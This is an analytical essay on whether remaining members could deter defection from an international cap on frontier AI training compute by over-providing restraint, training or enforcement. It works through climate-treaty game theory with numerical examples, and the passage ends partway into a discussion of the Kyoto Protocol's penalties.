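# Punishing defection by over-provision in an agreement to cap frontier AI training

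## What a training cap is and how members can respond to a defection

Punishment by over-provision is a way to hold an international agreement together when no court or police force can enforce it. The members commit in advance that if one of them defects (breaks the agreement), the rest will do more of something than they would then choose in their own interest, and enough that the defector gains nothing. Economists developed the idea for climate treaties. In one such design, the remaining members raise their own emissions until leaving no longer benefits the defector. Proposals to limit the training of frontier AI models (the most capable general-purpose systems of the day) face the same difficulty, because a state that drops out can hope to overtake those that keep their word. Whether over-provision would work there depends first on what the remaining members would do more of.

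### What the cap limits

A training cap is an agreed limit on the number of arithmetic operations used to train any one AI model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). One of the most complete drafts comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that expects superintelligent AI to cause human extinction if anyone builds it with present methods. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) proposes to ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and to require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Developers had passed the proposed limit before the draft appeared. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The strictest form of cap is a pause, under which nobody advances the frontier at all.

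There is no consensus on where to set the threshold. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, found proposals for international thresholds ranging from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, a ten-thousandfold difference. Some would prohibit training above the threshold, while others would supervise it. The thresholds that governments have adopted determine which developers owe the authorities extra duties, rather than capping training. The European Union's AI Act uses 10²⁵ FLOP, and President Biden's 2023 executive order used 10²⁶. Experts also disagree about which computing power to count, since a developer can use it to improve a model after the main training run or to let the model work longer on each question.

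Finke (2026) points out in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that better algorithms and data would keep improving models even under a cap on computing power. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP left unchanged for two years would allow a model that would have needed 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP at the start. Scher and colleagues therefore add restrictions on research, and other proposals provide for regular revision of the threshold. Computing power is still a practical thing to limit, because frontier training needs thousands of expensive chips, which a handful of firms make and inspectors can count.

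### Why each party would like to be the exception

If a cap works and makes a catastrophe less likely, every country is safer, including any that did not limit its own training. Such a country is free-riding on the others' restraint. The same temptation to free-ride troubles climate treaties.

The temptation to defect is stronger with AI, because a country that keeps training while its rivals hold back also gains ground on them. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models this as a game between two AI powers, one somewhat ahead of the other. Both do better by pausing together than by racing, because the risk of catastrophe falls, both save development costs, and neither loses its position. Yet each would do better still by advancing secretly while the other pauses, and a country that pauses alone leaves itself exposed. Gan assumes these payoffs rather than estimating them, but public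 statements by governments and companies fit the ordering. In September 2026, with US-China talks expected, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent ruled out an American pause, saying "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause" (quoted by the Center for American Progress, a think tank). Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, argues for tighter limits on its Chinese competitors' access to computing power. It thinks these limits could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months for the United States and its allies.

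The state leading the race has the least reason to join a treaty. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) treats the decision to join as another round of the same game, with the states starting from unequal positions. A state will stay out if it is likely enough to win the race, values winning highly enough and thinks catastrophe unlikely enough. Even a state with an 80% chance of winning can be better off joining, given plausible values for the other two quantities. If it would not be, the state behind can offer concessions to make up the difference.

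### Secret breach and open withdrawal

A member can defect openly, by withdrawing, or secretly, by training above the cap in a hidden facility while remaining in the agreement. Open withdrawal gives the others warning. The draft by Scher and colleagues requires 12 months' notice, during which the departing state must give up or permanently disable its large chip clusters and advanced chip-making equipment. Finke prefers four months' notice, roughly the shortest time in which anyone has built out a frontier data centre, so that members can react if an outsider starts to catch up. But notice protects the other members less than it seems to, because a state that leaves in order to train has a strong incentive to keep its chips. Scher and colleagues concede that barriers to exit are hard to build, since sanctions did not stop North Korea's weapons programme after it left the nuclear Non-Proliferation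 Treaty.

A secret breach gives no warning. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, report that satellites reliably find data centres that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough to run roughly 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. As algorithms improve, smaller data centres become sufficient for a breach. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to fail before the other two tasks they distinguish, controlling declared chips and tracking new ones.

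Theorists disagree about whether leaving an agreement or cheating on it is harder to deter. Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, argues that the worst a cheating member can do to the others is to behave as it would outside the treaty, so a threat strong enough to keep members from leaving will also keep them from cheating. Harstad (2024), in *On International Cooperation*, argues that cheating can be more tempting, because the other countries contribute less from the start if a country openly stays out, but keep contributing if it joins and cheats, until they notice. The lower the chance of detection, the less the agreement can require of its members. The two arguments differ in what they assume the other members can see. In Barrett's model, a breach looks exactly like an exit, and everyone responds to it in the same way. A training cap is closer to Harstad's case,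 because its members might search for months for a hidden cluster.

### Stability and credible threats

An agreement is internally stable if no member would gain by leaving alone, and externally stable if no outsider would gain by joining. Both conditions depend on how the other countries would respond. The usual assumption, as Finus (2008) describes it in *Game Theoretic Research on the Design of International Environmental Agreements*, is that the remaining members stay together and readjust their efforts to whatever now suits them best. A rival assumption is that after any departure the whole agreement dissolves and every country acts for itself. This response is harsh enough that even a treaty among all countries can hold, provided they make suitable payments to one another. Finus finds the rival assumption of little help in explaining why real environmental treaties struggle. Because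 the results of these models depend mostly on the assumed response, that assumption needs its own defence.

The defence works backwards from the moment after the defection, when the threat has already failed to deter. The threat is credible if the remaining members would still prefer to carry it out at that point. A member thinking of defecting can follow the same reasoning, and it will ignore any threat that the others would rather drop. Barrett also requires that the punishing countries not collectively prefer to call the punishment off, since diplomats can meet and talk. Theorists call a punishment that meets this requirement renegotiation-proof.

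### More restraint, more training or more enforcement

After a member defects from a training cap, the remaining members could increase their restraint by setting themselves a tighter cap to offset the danger from the defector's training, increase their own training by exceeding the cap, or increase enforcement by denying the defector chips, trade or access to computing services. Any of these becomes over-provision once the members do more of it than they would then choose to do for their own sake.

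Such a response can deter defection only if it lowers the defector's payoff and the responders would still choose it once the defection has happened.

Other members can hurt a defector by training more, because this takes away the lead it broke the agreement to gain. In Gan's model, a government that discovers a secret advance in time restarts its own development, since recovering its position is worth the extra cost and risk. Restarting is in the government's own interest, so the response is credible without any special commitment. Training even faster, purely to punish, would be over-provision, and it would also expose the responders to the added risk of catastrophe. Scher and colleagues foresee leaders weighing the danger of a rival's covert project against the danger of abandoning the agreement and building the technology themselves.

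Members that enforce the cap continue to observe it themselves. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the treaty's executive council can order extra monitoring, demand the surrender of hardware and call for sanctions, and members may, as a last resort, use cyber sabotage or military strikes on data centres. Milder measures that restrict access to chips and computing have received less attention than one might expect. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, three include export controls on AI chips, two include controls on chipmaking equipment, and one would restrict non-members' access to cloud computing. Such measures have force because a single Dutch company, ASML, makes the most advanced lithography machines and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes nearly all advanced logic chips.

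How much force these responses would have is less certain. Anthropic, which competes with the Chinese laboratories, says these laboratories have stayed close behind the frontier by exploiting loopholes in American export controls and harvesting the outputs of American models. Finke assumes that members will be unable to shut down one another's training, in which case a great power would comply mainly to protect its reputation. Members that enforce the cap also lose trade or risk escalation, so the second test applies here too.

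### A four-party example

A small example shows why it matters which of the three the members increase. In Barrett's version of the free-riding problem, each party supplies either one unit of restraint or none. If *z* parties supply a unit, a party that supplies nothing receives *bz*, and a supplier receives *dz* − *c*, where *c* is the cost of its unit. With four parties, a cost of 1, and a benefit of 0.3 to every party from each unit (*b* = *d* = 0.3), a unit is worth 1.2 to the group but only 0.3 to the party that supplies it. The group therefore gains from restraint, but each party does better by leaving it to the others.

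| Situation | Units of restraint | Payoff to the leaver | Payoff to each of the other three |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four comply | 4 | 0.2 (as a member) | 0.2 |
| One leaves, three carry on | 3 | 0.9 | −0.1 |
| One leaves, three double their restraint | 6 | 1.8 | −0.2 |
| One leaves, three stop | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If one of the four parties leaves and the other three carry on as before, the leaver's payoff rises from 0.2 to 0.9. Doubling their restraint would neither deter leaving nor serve the three, because it would raise the leaver's payoff to 1.8 and push them further into loss. If the three stop instead, the leaver ends with 0, which is less than the 0.2 it had as a member. They would choose to stop, since 0 is better than the −0.1 they would get by carrying on. The threat to stop is therefore credible and the agreement of four is internally stable, although carrying out the threat would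 leave no restraint at all.

The result depends on the number of parties. With a fifth party that has the same payoffs, full compliance gives everyone 0.5. If one party then leaves, the other four get 0.2 each by continuing to comply and 0 by stopping, so they continue, and the leaver gets 1.2. The agreement settles at four members and one free-rider. None of the four will leave, because the remaining three would then stop complying, and the free-rider will not rejoin, because its payoff would fall from 1.2 to 0.5. Barrett proves more generally that the more countries there are, the more the punishers hurt themselves by withdrawing their cooperation. Full cooperation therefore survives only among a "small" number of countries, and how small depends on the payoffs.

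The table probably makes extra restraint look better than it is for a training cap, because it includes only the shared benefit of safety. It leaves out the longer lead a defector gains when its rivals tighten their own cap.

Providing more of a good can still punish a leaver if the members can keep the benefits to themselves. Finus contrasts environmental treaties with "club good" agreements such as NATO and the World Trade Organization, whose benefits go only to members. If the 0.3 in the example reached only those who supply restraint, a leaver would immediately receive 0, and it would miss out on more as the others supplied more. Nobody can withhold a lower risk of catastrophe from a leaver, but members of a cap could reserve other benefits for one another, such as security guarantees or access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, which Scher and colleagues suggest as inducements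 to join. The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, whose main benefit also reaches everyone, achieves a similar effect by restricting trade between parties and non-parties.

Another exception is specific to technology, where a country that is behind learns from the leader. In Gan's illustrative scenario, the follower starts six months behind and gets 81% of its initial progress from the spread of the leader's advances, so it needs 12 months to catch a leader that has halted. If the leader responded to such a follower's defection with still more restraint, the defector would have less to copy and would progress more slowly, but the restraint would also let it close the gap.

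## An emissions treaty designed so that leaving does not pay

The parties in the four-party example could respond to an exit only by continuing their restraint or abandoning it altogether. Countries in a climate treaty can adjust their emissions by small amounts, so in principle they can make the punishment just large enough to cancel the gain from leaving. Masoudi (2022), in *Designed to be stable*, calculates the size of that punishment. The proposed treaty's schedule, which Masoudi calls the farsighted rule, sets the members' emissions for every possible number of members.

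After a member leaves, the schedule has the remaining members over-provide pollution, which the treaty is meant to reduce. Under a training cap, the equivalent would be for the remaining members to train more.

### Benefits, damage and the order of moves

The model has *k* identical countries. Each benefits from its own emissions, which accompany production, and suffers damage from the world's total. Masoudi's worked example uses a common quadratic form, in which a country that emits *e* while the world emits *E* has a welfare of

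*w* = *αe* − ½*e*² − ½*βE*².

The first two terms are the benefit a country gets from its own emissions. Each extra unit adds less than the one before, until the benefit peaks when *e* reaches *α*. The last term is the damage, which grows faster the more the world already emits. A country acting alone raises its emissions until the benefit of one more unit, *α* − *e*, equals the damage that unit does to the country itself, *βE*. Countries acting together count the damage to all *k* of them, *kβE*, and so emit less.

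Events follow in three stages. An international agency, such as the United Nations climate body, announces the schedule; it can advise governments but not compel them. Every country then decides, independently and at the same time, whether to join, and any country may. Finally, the members emit what the schedule prescribes for a treaty of that size, and each non-member chooses the emissions that suit it best. If *s* members emit *m* each, a non-member's best response is to emit

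*n* = (*α* − *βsm*) / (1 + *β*(*k* − *s*)).

Outsiders emit slightly less when members emit more, because each further unit then does more damage.

In most earlier models, countries join first, and the members then set their emissions at the level that is best for them as a group. If the members commit to this level before the outsiders choose theirs, economists call them Stackelberg leaders. Their choice is the natural benchmark for over-provision here. Finus, Furini and Rohrer (2024), in *The Stackelberg vs. Nash-Cournot Folk-theorem in International Environmental Agreements*, note that studies commonly report larger stable treaties when members lead than when all countries choose at once. In Masoudi's example, however, the stable treaty has two members either way.

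### Setting the punishment

Masoudi builds the schedule backwards, starting with the treaty that includes every country. Its members maximise their joint welfare, so each emits *α*/(1 + *βk*²) and receives a payoff of *α*²/(2(1 + *βk*²)). The next step removes one country and finds the emissions of the remaining *k* − 1 members at which the outsider, making its best response, gets exactly what it would have had as a member. Those emissions also determine the payoff of the *k* − 1 members, which becomes the target for the next step, in which a second country leaves. The procedure continues down to a treaty of two. If the only aim is to keep the full treaty together, the step with one country missing is enough.

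With the quadratic form there is a shortcut. Because the leaver sets *α* − *e* equal to *βE*, its welfare depends on total emissions alone:

*w* = ½*α*² − ½*β*(1 + *β*)*E*².

The remaining members therefore only have to raise the world total to *αk*/√((1 + *β*)(1 + *βk*²)), the level at which the leaver's welfare equals that of a member of the full treaty. The formula also shows that they cannot punish the leaver alone, because their extra emissions affect it only through the climate they share.

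### Seven countries

Masoudi's numerical example has seven countries, with *α* = 7 and *β* = 0.007. The table compares the full treaty with three possible responses to one country leaving.

| Situation | Emissions of each remaining member | Total emissions | Welfare of each remaining member | Welfare of the leaver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All seven belong | 5.212 | 36.485 | 18.243 | 18.243 (as a member) |
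| One leaves, six respond in their own interest | 5.374 | 38.974 | 17.862 | 19.146 |
| One leaves, six follow the farsighted rule | 5.905 | 42.135 | 17.687 | 18.243 |
| One leaves, the treaty collapses | 6.673 | 46.711 | 16.810 | 16.810 |

If the six respond in their own interest, they relax their limits a little and the leaver gains 0.904. Others would then have the same reason to leave, and under this response only a treaty of two is stable. With that treaty, total emissions would be 46.137, barely below the 46.711 that the seven would emit with no treaty.

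Under the farsighted rule, the six raise their emissions about 13% above the full-treaty level, and the leaver's gain disappears. The full treaty cuts world emissions by 10.2 units. After an exit, the six would preserve 7.7 of those units if they acted only in their own interest. Carrying out the punishment preserves only 4.6, less than half of the original cut.

The six lose fairly little by punishing the leaver because they also benefit from the extra production. When each goes from 5.374 to 5.905, it gains 0.722 from production and suffers 0.897 in added damage, a net loss of 0.176. The leaver suffers the same added damage without any offsetting gain. Even so, the six together lose 1.054 to impose a loss of 0.904 on the leaver.

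### Whether the six would carry it out

Masoudi argues that the punishment is credible because following the schedule is in the remaining members' own interest. But in the table, once a country has left, the six remaining members get 17.862 each if they respond in their own interest and only 17.687 if they punish. The model has no later period in which a reputation for toughness, or the leaver's return, could make up the difference.

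The formal result holds only because of how the game is set up. Masoudi looks for a subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which each player's plan is still its best at every later stage. But the members make no decision in the last stage, because the schedule sets their emissions. If they could choose again as a group then, they would choose 5.374, and a country thinking of leaving would expect them to.

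Softening the punishment means cutting each member's emissions below 5.905, which takes a joint decision by the six. A member acting alone would raise its emissions to about 6.70. The threat therefore fails Barrett's test for being renegotiation-proof.

Masoudi replies that falling back on the self-interested response is no real alternative, since free-riding would then break up the treaty. A rational government therefore negotiates with the attitude that "I only negotiate a contract which is stable", as an anonymous referee put it. This is a good reason to adopt the schedule before anyone has signed. Without it, countries can expect the treaty of two, which gives members 16.855 and outsiders 16.998. With it, they get 18.243, provided that everyone believes the threat. Each would therefore gain at least 1.2 if all could bind themselves. After an exit, however, the relevant figures are 17.687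 and 17.862, and the attitude the six had when they signed changes neither figure.

The reply thus assumes that signing the treaty binds the members to carry out the punishment even when all six would rather amend the treaty. This fits oddly with the rest of the model, in which any country may leave at will and the agency cannot enforce anything. If governments could bind one another to punish, they could presumably also bind one another to stay.

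One of the variants that Masoudi offers to readers who dislike the agency shows the difficulty. Countries first join, and the members then choose the emissions that are best for the group. They also agree on what the rest would emit if one more member left. Suppose the seventh country leaves and the other six repeat this procedure. They would emit 5.374 each and threaten that, if another country left, the remaining five would emit about 6.00. The procedure gives them no reason to punish the country that has already left, so that country keeps its 19.146.

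The members would do better by ignoring the rule at every treaty size in the schedule, although they would gain less from doing so in a smaller treaty.

| Members remaining | Emissions of each under the rule | Welfare of each under the rule | Welfare of each if they respond in their own interest | Cost to each of following the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 5.905 | 17.687 | 17.862 | 0.176 |
| 5 | 6.117 | 17.344 | 17.516 | 0.172 |
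| 4 | 6.252 | 17.114 | 17.221 | 0.107 |
| 3 | 6.354 | 16.956 | 16.995 | 0.039 |
| 2 | 6.442 | 16.853 | 16.855 | 0.002 |

The model also leaves out secret breaches. Finus points out that models of treaty membership generally assume that members comply. In the seven-country example, a member that secretly emitted 6.734, the amount best for itself, while the others stayed at 5.212 would get 19.409. That is more than a country that leaves openly gets even when nobody punishes it. The schedule depends on the number of members, so it prescribes no response to a member that cheats.

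### The threat of collapse

An earlier proposal, made by Parkash Chander and Henry Tulkens in the 1990s, relied on the harsher threat that any exit would dissolve the whole treaty. They call the agreements that remain stable under this threat the γ-core. In the seven-country example, collapse would leave the defector with 16.810, compared with the 18.243 it had as a member.

Masoudi correctly presents the farsighted rule as the milder of the two threats. Collapse would leave each of the six 1.053 worse off than the self-interested response would, six times the loss under the farsighted rule.

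Barrett had objected that the threat of collapse is not credible. Chander and Tulkens (2006), in *Cooperation, Stability and Self-Enforcement in International Environmental Agreements*, answer that tolerating a leaver would be irrational, at least when it has a large share of the emissions to cut or of the costs to bear. Its exit would do so much harm that the others do better to keep it in by threatening to break apart. This again explains why they would want to make the threat, but not why they would carry it out. After an exit, six countries with 17.862 each would still have to prefer 16.810, even though breaking apart would add to the harm already done.

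*The γ-Core and Coalition Formation* (Chander, 2003) gives a fuller defence by considering what happens after the collapse. In its example, three identical countries get 1/3 each when all cooperate. If one leaves and the other two stay together, the leaver gets 3/8 and the other two get 1/8 each. If those two also split up, everyone gets 0. But if the three can then negotiate again, Chander argues that full cooperation is the only arrangement that can emerge from complete breakdown. The two would then get 1/3 each instead of 1/8, so farsighted countries would accept a temporary collapse.

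The conclusion depends on the treaty re-forming. Chander acknowledges that it fails in models where groups of countries can split but never merge, since the pair then stays together and the leaver keeps its 3/8. The length of the breakdown also matters. With Masoudi's figures, each of the six would lose 1.053 for every period of collapse and gain 0.380 for every period of restored cooperation, so the restored treaty would have to last nearly three times as long as the breakdown for them to break even. Repeated-game models deal with how later gains can offset earlier losses, but such gains cannot support either threat when countries choose their emissions only once.

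### Countries that foresee further exits

Masoudi uses the word "farsighted" in an unusual way. Elsewhere in the field, it describes countries that foresee how others will react to their leaving, where those reactions follow from the others' own interests rather than from a schedule. Diamantoudi and Sartzetakis take this approach in *International Environmental Agreements* and find that stable treaties can be much larger than some earlier models allowed, although not always efficient. *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* (Grabisch, Parilina and colleagues, 2026) places this approach between the optimistic belief that the remaining members will stay together and the pessimistic one that the whole treaty will fall apart.

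This kind of foresight changes the seven-country example. Suppose that members respond in their own interest, that no one has promised to punish, and that one exit may lead to others. A treaty of four would hold, because if one member left, the remaining three would soon become two, and the country that left first would end with 16.998 instead of 17.221. A treaty of five would not hold, because a member could leave the other four and go from 17.516 to 17.881. A treaty of six would not hold either, because a member that left would expect another to follow, and would then get 17.881 as an outsider to the treaty of four instead of 17.862 as a member of the six.

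A country that left the full treaty should therefore expect to end up with 17.881 rather than 19.146. It has 18.243 as a member, so it stays, and the treaty of seven is stable without any over-provision. The country is deterred by the prospect that others would then leave too, for their own benefit. This deterrent is fragile, because members of the treaty of six gain only 0.019 by leaving, and if they stayed, the first leaver would get the full 19.146.

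Vosooghi, Arvaniti and van der Ploeg (2022), in *Self-enforcing climate coalitions for farsighted countries*, find the same sizes in a richer model that combines economic growth with the climate and allows countries to differ in wealth, productivity and fossil fuel reserves. When governments are patient, the number of signatories to any treaty is always a Tribonacci number (1, 2, 4, 7, 13, 24, 44 and so on, where each number from 7 onward is the sum of the three before it). All countries join a single treaty only if their total number is in this sequence, so seven countries would but eight would not. The result still holds if countries can leave a treaty and negotiate again.

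Masoudi's reply is also strongest when further exits are possible. If six members expect their treaty to shrink to four, they can expect an average of 17.441 each, including the two that leave. The farsighted rule would give them a higher 17.687, provided it prevents further exits. It relies on the threat to punish the next exit, but the five members left after that exit would have the same reason not to carry out the threat.

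### Making leaving strictly worse

The basic schedule leaves a country exactly indifferent between staying and leaving. It also makes every smaller treaty stable, because an outsider gains nothing by joining, so the full treaty may not form. Masoudi therefore requires that leaving make a country strictly worse off. An outsider then gains by joining a treaty of any size, and Masoudi concludes that full membership is the only equilibrium.

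Finus observes, however, that when countries decide simultaneously, having no treaty is also always an equilibrium, because one country's announcement that it will join changes nothing unless a second does the same. Joining never makes a country worse off under Masoudi's rule, so governments that can talk to each other should be able to get out of this equilibrium.

The strict version makes the punishment harsher. To leave the seventh country 0.1 worse off than a member, the other six would have to emit 5.961 each, bringing total emissions to 42.470. Each of the six would lose 0.215 by punishing, up from 0.176. A wider margin protects the treaty better against miscalculation, but it also gives the six more reason not to carry out the threat if a country leaves.

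### Unequal countries

Because real countries differ, a single schedule based on the number of members no longer works. Masoudi's extension gives the treaty a separate plan for each country that might leave, designed to remove whatever that country would gain by leaving. Seven countries need seven plans, each setting emission levels for the six remaining members. Some plans may involve no over-provision, since a country that would lose by leaving needs no other deterrent.

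Masoudi states that the method works regardless of how countries differ. But in the equations for this case, countries can differ in how much they benefit from emissions, while all have the same damage function. Differences in damage are harder to handle because extra emissions cannot punish a country that they hardly harm.

Suppose that one of the seven countries has a damage parameter of 0.001 and the other six keep 0.007. If all seven maximise their joint welfare and make no payments to each other, this country gets a payoff of 22.479. It would get 23.395 with no treaty, so even the threat of the treaty collapsing would not keep it in. To deter it from leaving by over-provision, the other six would have to emit about 9.4 each, bringing total emissions to 63.5. That is far above 7 each, the level beyond which a country gains nothing from emitting more, even if it ignores the damage.

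Payments between members can solve this. In the treaty that Chander and Tulkens propose, each country receives enough to cover the cost of its emission cuts and pays in proportion to the damage it avoids at the margin. Under this formula, the low-damage country would get 23.584 as a member. Total emissions of 42.8, or just under 6 from each of the other six, would then be enough to cancel its gain from leaving. The payments therefore make the threat feasible, though the six would still have to be willing to carry it out.

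### Later work on the rule

The farsighted rule seems to have attracted little discussion. Nahid Masoudi's author page on RePEc, a large index of economics papers, lists works that cite several of Masoudi's other articles but none that cite the article on this rule. The index can analyse only a minority of publications, so it may have missed some citations. In their literature review, Grabisch and colleagues mention earlier work by Masoudi on adaptation to climate change but not the rule.

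The paper's model includes a different deterrent, a cost that a country must pay when it leaves, which can make larger treaties stable. In the seven-country example, a charge of 0.904 would cancel the leaver's gain without any extra emissions, so the other six would have good reason to demand it. They would still need a way to collect it from a sovereign state that had left the treaty.

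## Proposed punishments in climate treaties, and what members did after exits

Under the farsighted rule, the punishing countries have no later round in which to recover their loss. Real governments meet every year, so game theorists also model treaties as repeated games, in which the same countries choose their emissions each round. In these models, defection is an open breach that every country sees before the next round begins. Countries that lose by punishing a breach can recover the loss in later rounds if the treaty survives. Members also have time to demand that the violator make amends.

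### How later rounds can repay the punishers

Under the harshest strategy of this kind, called Grim, everyone cooperates until one country fails to, and then nobody cooperates again. In the four-party example (where a unit of restraint costs its supplier 1 and gives every party 0.3), a violator gets 0.9 once and 0 in every later round. Complying would have given it 0.2 a round, so after four rounds of punishment it is worse off. No party gains by resuming cooperation alone, since it would get −0.7. But all four would gain by starting again together, so Grim fails Barrett's renegotiation test, and a violator that expects a fresh start has little reason to fear the punishment.

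Barrett's alternative is a strategy called Getting-Even, under which each party supplies its unit unless it has defaulted less often than some other party. After one default, the violator alone supplies a unit for one round, and then all four resume. The violator gets 0.9 in the round it defaults and −0.7 in the punishment round, for a total of 0.2, compared with 0.4 for two rounds of compliance. The other three each get 0.3 in the punishment round, more than the 0.2 they get under full compliance, so they have no reason to call the punishment off, which makes it renegotiation-proof.

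Here the violator over-provides restraint. It could get 0 in the punishment round by supplying nothing, but it accepts −0.7 because doing so returns its payoff to 0.2 a round afterward. This is worthwhile only if the country cares about the future, and Barrett assumes that countries barely discount later rounds.

This arrangement also fails with five parties. The four punishers would get only 0.3 from the violator's single unit, less than the 0.5 that full compliance brings, so they would rather forgive the violator. In general, Getting-Even can sustain an agreement among *N* countries only if *N* is no larger than (*b* + *c*)/*d*, which is 4.33 in this example. Barrett proves that no other strategy does better under the same assumptions. The limit is two countries when *b* and *d* are both 3 and *c* is 4. It rises to 150 when *b* and *d* are both 1 and *c* is 149, but each country would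 then pay 149 for benefits of 150.

Barrett concludes that nearly universal cooperation is possible only where there is little to gain from it. The ozone layer is the main example. Each industrial country stood to gain so much from banning ozone-depleting chemicals that it would have done so alone, so the Montreal Protocol had only to bring in poorer countries and keep production from moving to non-members. Karp and Sakamoto (2018) dispute the general claim in *Sober optimism and the formation of international environmental agreements*. They show that in another standard model, the size of a stable treaty does not consistently rise or fall as the value of cooperation increases.

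Members can also keep everyone in the treaty by asking less of each party. *Literature Review of Repeated Game Analyses on International Environmental Agreements* (Fujita and Takashima, 2016) describes Barrett's later proposal for such a "consensus treaty". Suppose that five parties each supply 0.6 of a unit, and that a returning violator must supply a full unit alone. Compliance is then worth 0.3 a round to each party, the same as each punisher gets during the punishment, so the punishers no longer gain by forgiving the violator. But the five parties supply only 3 units in total, while a treaty of four with one free-rider supplies 4. Economists describe this as a choice between a "narrow but deep" treaty and a "broad but shallow" one.

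### Letting only some members punish

The trouble with the fifth party comes from everyone punishing at once, which destroys most of the restraint the treaty secures. Froyn and Hovi proposed in 2008 that only a fixed number of members should punish. *A Full Participation Agreement on Global Emission Reduction through Strategic Investments* (Kratzsch, Sieg and Stegemann, 2011) describes this strategy, called Penance-*m*. If one country fails to cut its emissions, *m* others stop cutting theirs for the next round, while all remaining countries, including the violator, make their cuts. A country that should punish but does not becomes a violator itself.

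The table applies this to ten parties with the same payoffs as before and three punishers.

| Round | Violator | Each of the three punishers | Each of the other six |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten comply | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| One party falls short | 2.7 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Three punish | 1.1 | 2.1 | 1.1 |

The violator gains 0.7 and loses 0.9 a round later. That deters it if a payoff in the next round is worth at least 78% of the same payoff now. The punishers get 2.1, more than the 2.0 they would get by forgiving. With only two punishers, the violator would lose 0.6, less than it gained, and with four, the punishers would get 1.8 and prefer to forgive. In general, the number of punishers *m* must lie between (*c* − *d*)/(*δd*) and *c*/*d*, where *δ* is the weight that countries place on the next round. Neither limit depends on the number of parties, so three punishers would also be enough in a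 treaty with a hundred.

Asheim and Holtsmark (2009), in *Renegotiation-Proof Climate Agreements with Full Participation*, extend the result to countries that can choose any level of emissions. In their model, a treaty can include every country, require the efficient cuts and still be renegotiation-proof if countries value the future enough.

The renegotiation test in these models is lenient, though, because it requires only that the punishers prefer to go ahead. In the example, six parties that did nothing wrong lose as much in the punishment round as the violator does. Together these seven lose 6.3, while the three punishers gain 0.3 in total, so the seven could get the punishment cancelled by paying each punisher a little over 0.1. The model leaves out such payments, but diplomats often make them.

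Someone also has to choose the punishers. *International environmental agreements with the formation of multiple coalitions* points out that countries will want the role because they would gain from it. It proposes dividing the members into groups of two or three, each of which punishes its own violators. Cooperation within these groups survives if countries value the next round at least half as much as the present one.

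These punishments require patience, which is difficult for governments that face elections. Kratzsch and colleagues find that no number of punishers will work if politicians are too short-sighted or emission cuts cost too much. They propose that one country pay for research until cuts become cheap enough for the treaty to hold. Grabisch and colleagues caution that results from infinitely long games may be hard to apply to relations between states.

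### Making the violator do more

Heitzig, Lessmann and Zou (2011), in *Self-enforcing strategies to deter free-riding in the climate change mitigation game*, avoid most of the harm to bystanders by keeping the total cut constant and changing only who makes it. They call their strategy linear compensation. Each country starts with an agreed target. After every round, its duty for the next one is

new duty = target + (own shortfall − average shortfall) × factor.

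For example, three countries might each have a target of 10 units, with a factor of 1.5. In the first round, country A delivers 7 and the other two deliver 10. A's shortfall is 3 and the average shortfall is 1, so A owes 10 + (3 − 1) × 1.5 = 13 in the second round. The others owe 10 + (0 − 1) × 1.5 = 8.5 each. The total remains 30. If everyone delivers these amounts, all three return to 10 in the third round.

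To see why this deters A, suppose that a unit costs its supplier 1 and benefits each country by one third. A saves 3 by supplying 3 units too few and loses 1 in benefits, a net gain of 2. In the next round it supplies 3 extra units at a cost of 3, but gets no extra benefit because the others supply 3 fewer. A therefore loses overall if it values the next round at more than two thirds of the present one. The other two countries lose 1 each from the breach but save 1.5 each from the punishment, so they will not agree to waive it.

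Linear compensation thus reverses the farsighted rule. The violator over-provides restraint, and the other members do less than their original share. As long as the violator compensates, the breach harms the climate only in the round when it occurs. A small accidental shortfall brings only a small correction, and Heitzig and colleagues prove that no group of countries can gain by deviating together.

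The scheme looks different when A does not make up its shortfall. The table compares a country that makes it up in the second round with one that keeps delivering 7.

| Round | A pays: A's duty | A pays: duty of each other country | A pays: total delivered | A refuses: A's duty | A refuses: duty of each other country | A refuses: total delivered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 27 | 10 | 10 | 27 |
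| 2 | 13 | 8.5 | 30 | 13 | 8.5 | 24 |
| 3 | 10 | 10 | 30 | 16 | 7 | 21 |
| 4 | 10 | 10 | 30 | 19 | 5.5 | 18 |

A's growing debt exists only on paper, while the other two members actually cut less each round. By the eighth round their required cuts would be negative, meaning they would emit more than they would with no climate policy at all. They would then be over-providing pollution, as under the farsighted rule. Heitzig and colleagues expect that rational countries would never let it go that far. They acknowledge that their proof requires the prospective losses to have no upper limit, and that otherwise the outcome depends on the actual costs and benefits. A country that openly withdraws is in the same position as one that refuses to make the cuts it owes, so the scheme again relies on the other members to punish it by damaging the climate they share.

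Heitzig and colleagues also assume that everyone's contributions become public after each round, and they leave imperfect monitoring to later work. A breach would therefore go unpunished for as long as it stayed secret.

Under a training cap, the equivalent of linear compensation would be to reduce the violator's computing allowance for the following year and share the difference among the others. This would repair less of the harm than linear compensation does for emissions. A country can offset this year's excess tonne with an extra cut next year, but a developer that has trained a model above the cap still has the model after its allowance is reduced. Fujita and Takashima note that in most repeated-game models of climate treaties, earlier emissions have no effect on later rounds, an assumption they call arguably implausible even for the climate.

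### Kyoto's 30% penalty and Canada's withdrawal

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 was also designed to make violators do more. It gave about 40 industrialised countries emission targets for 2008 to 2012. Under rules the parties settled in 2001, a country that exceeded its allowance would lose 1.3 times the excess from its allowance for the next period. It would also have to submit a recovery plan, and it could not sell emission permits in the meantime.

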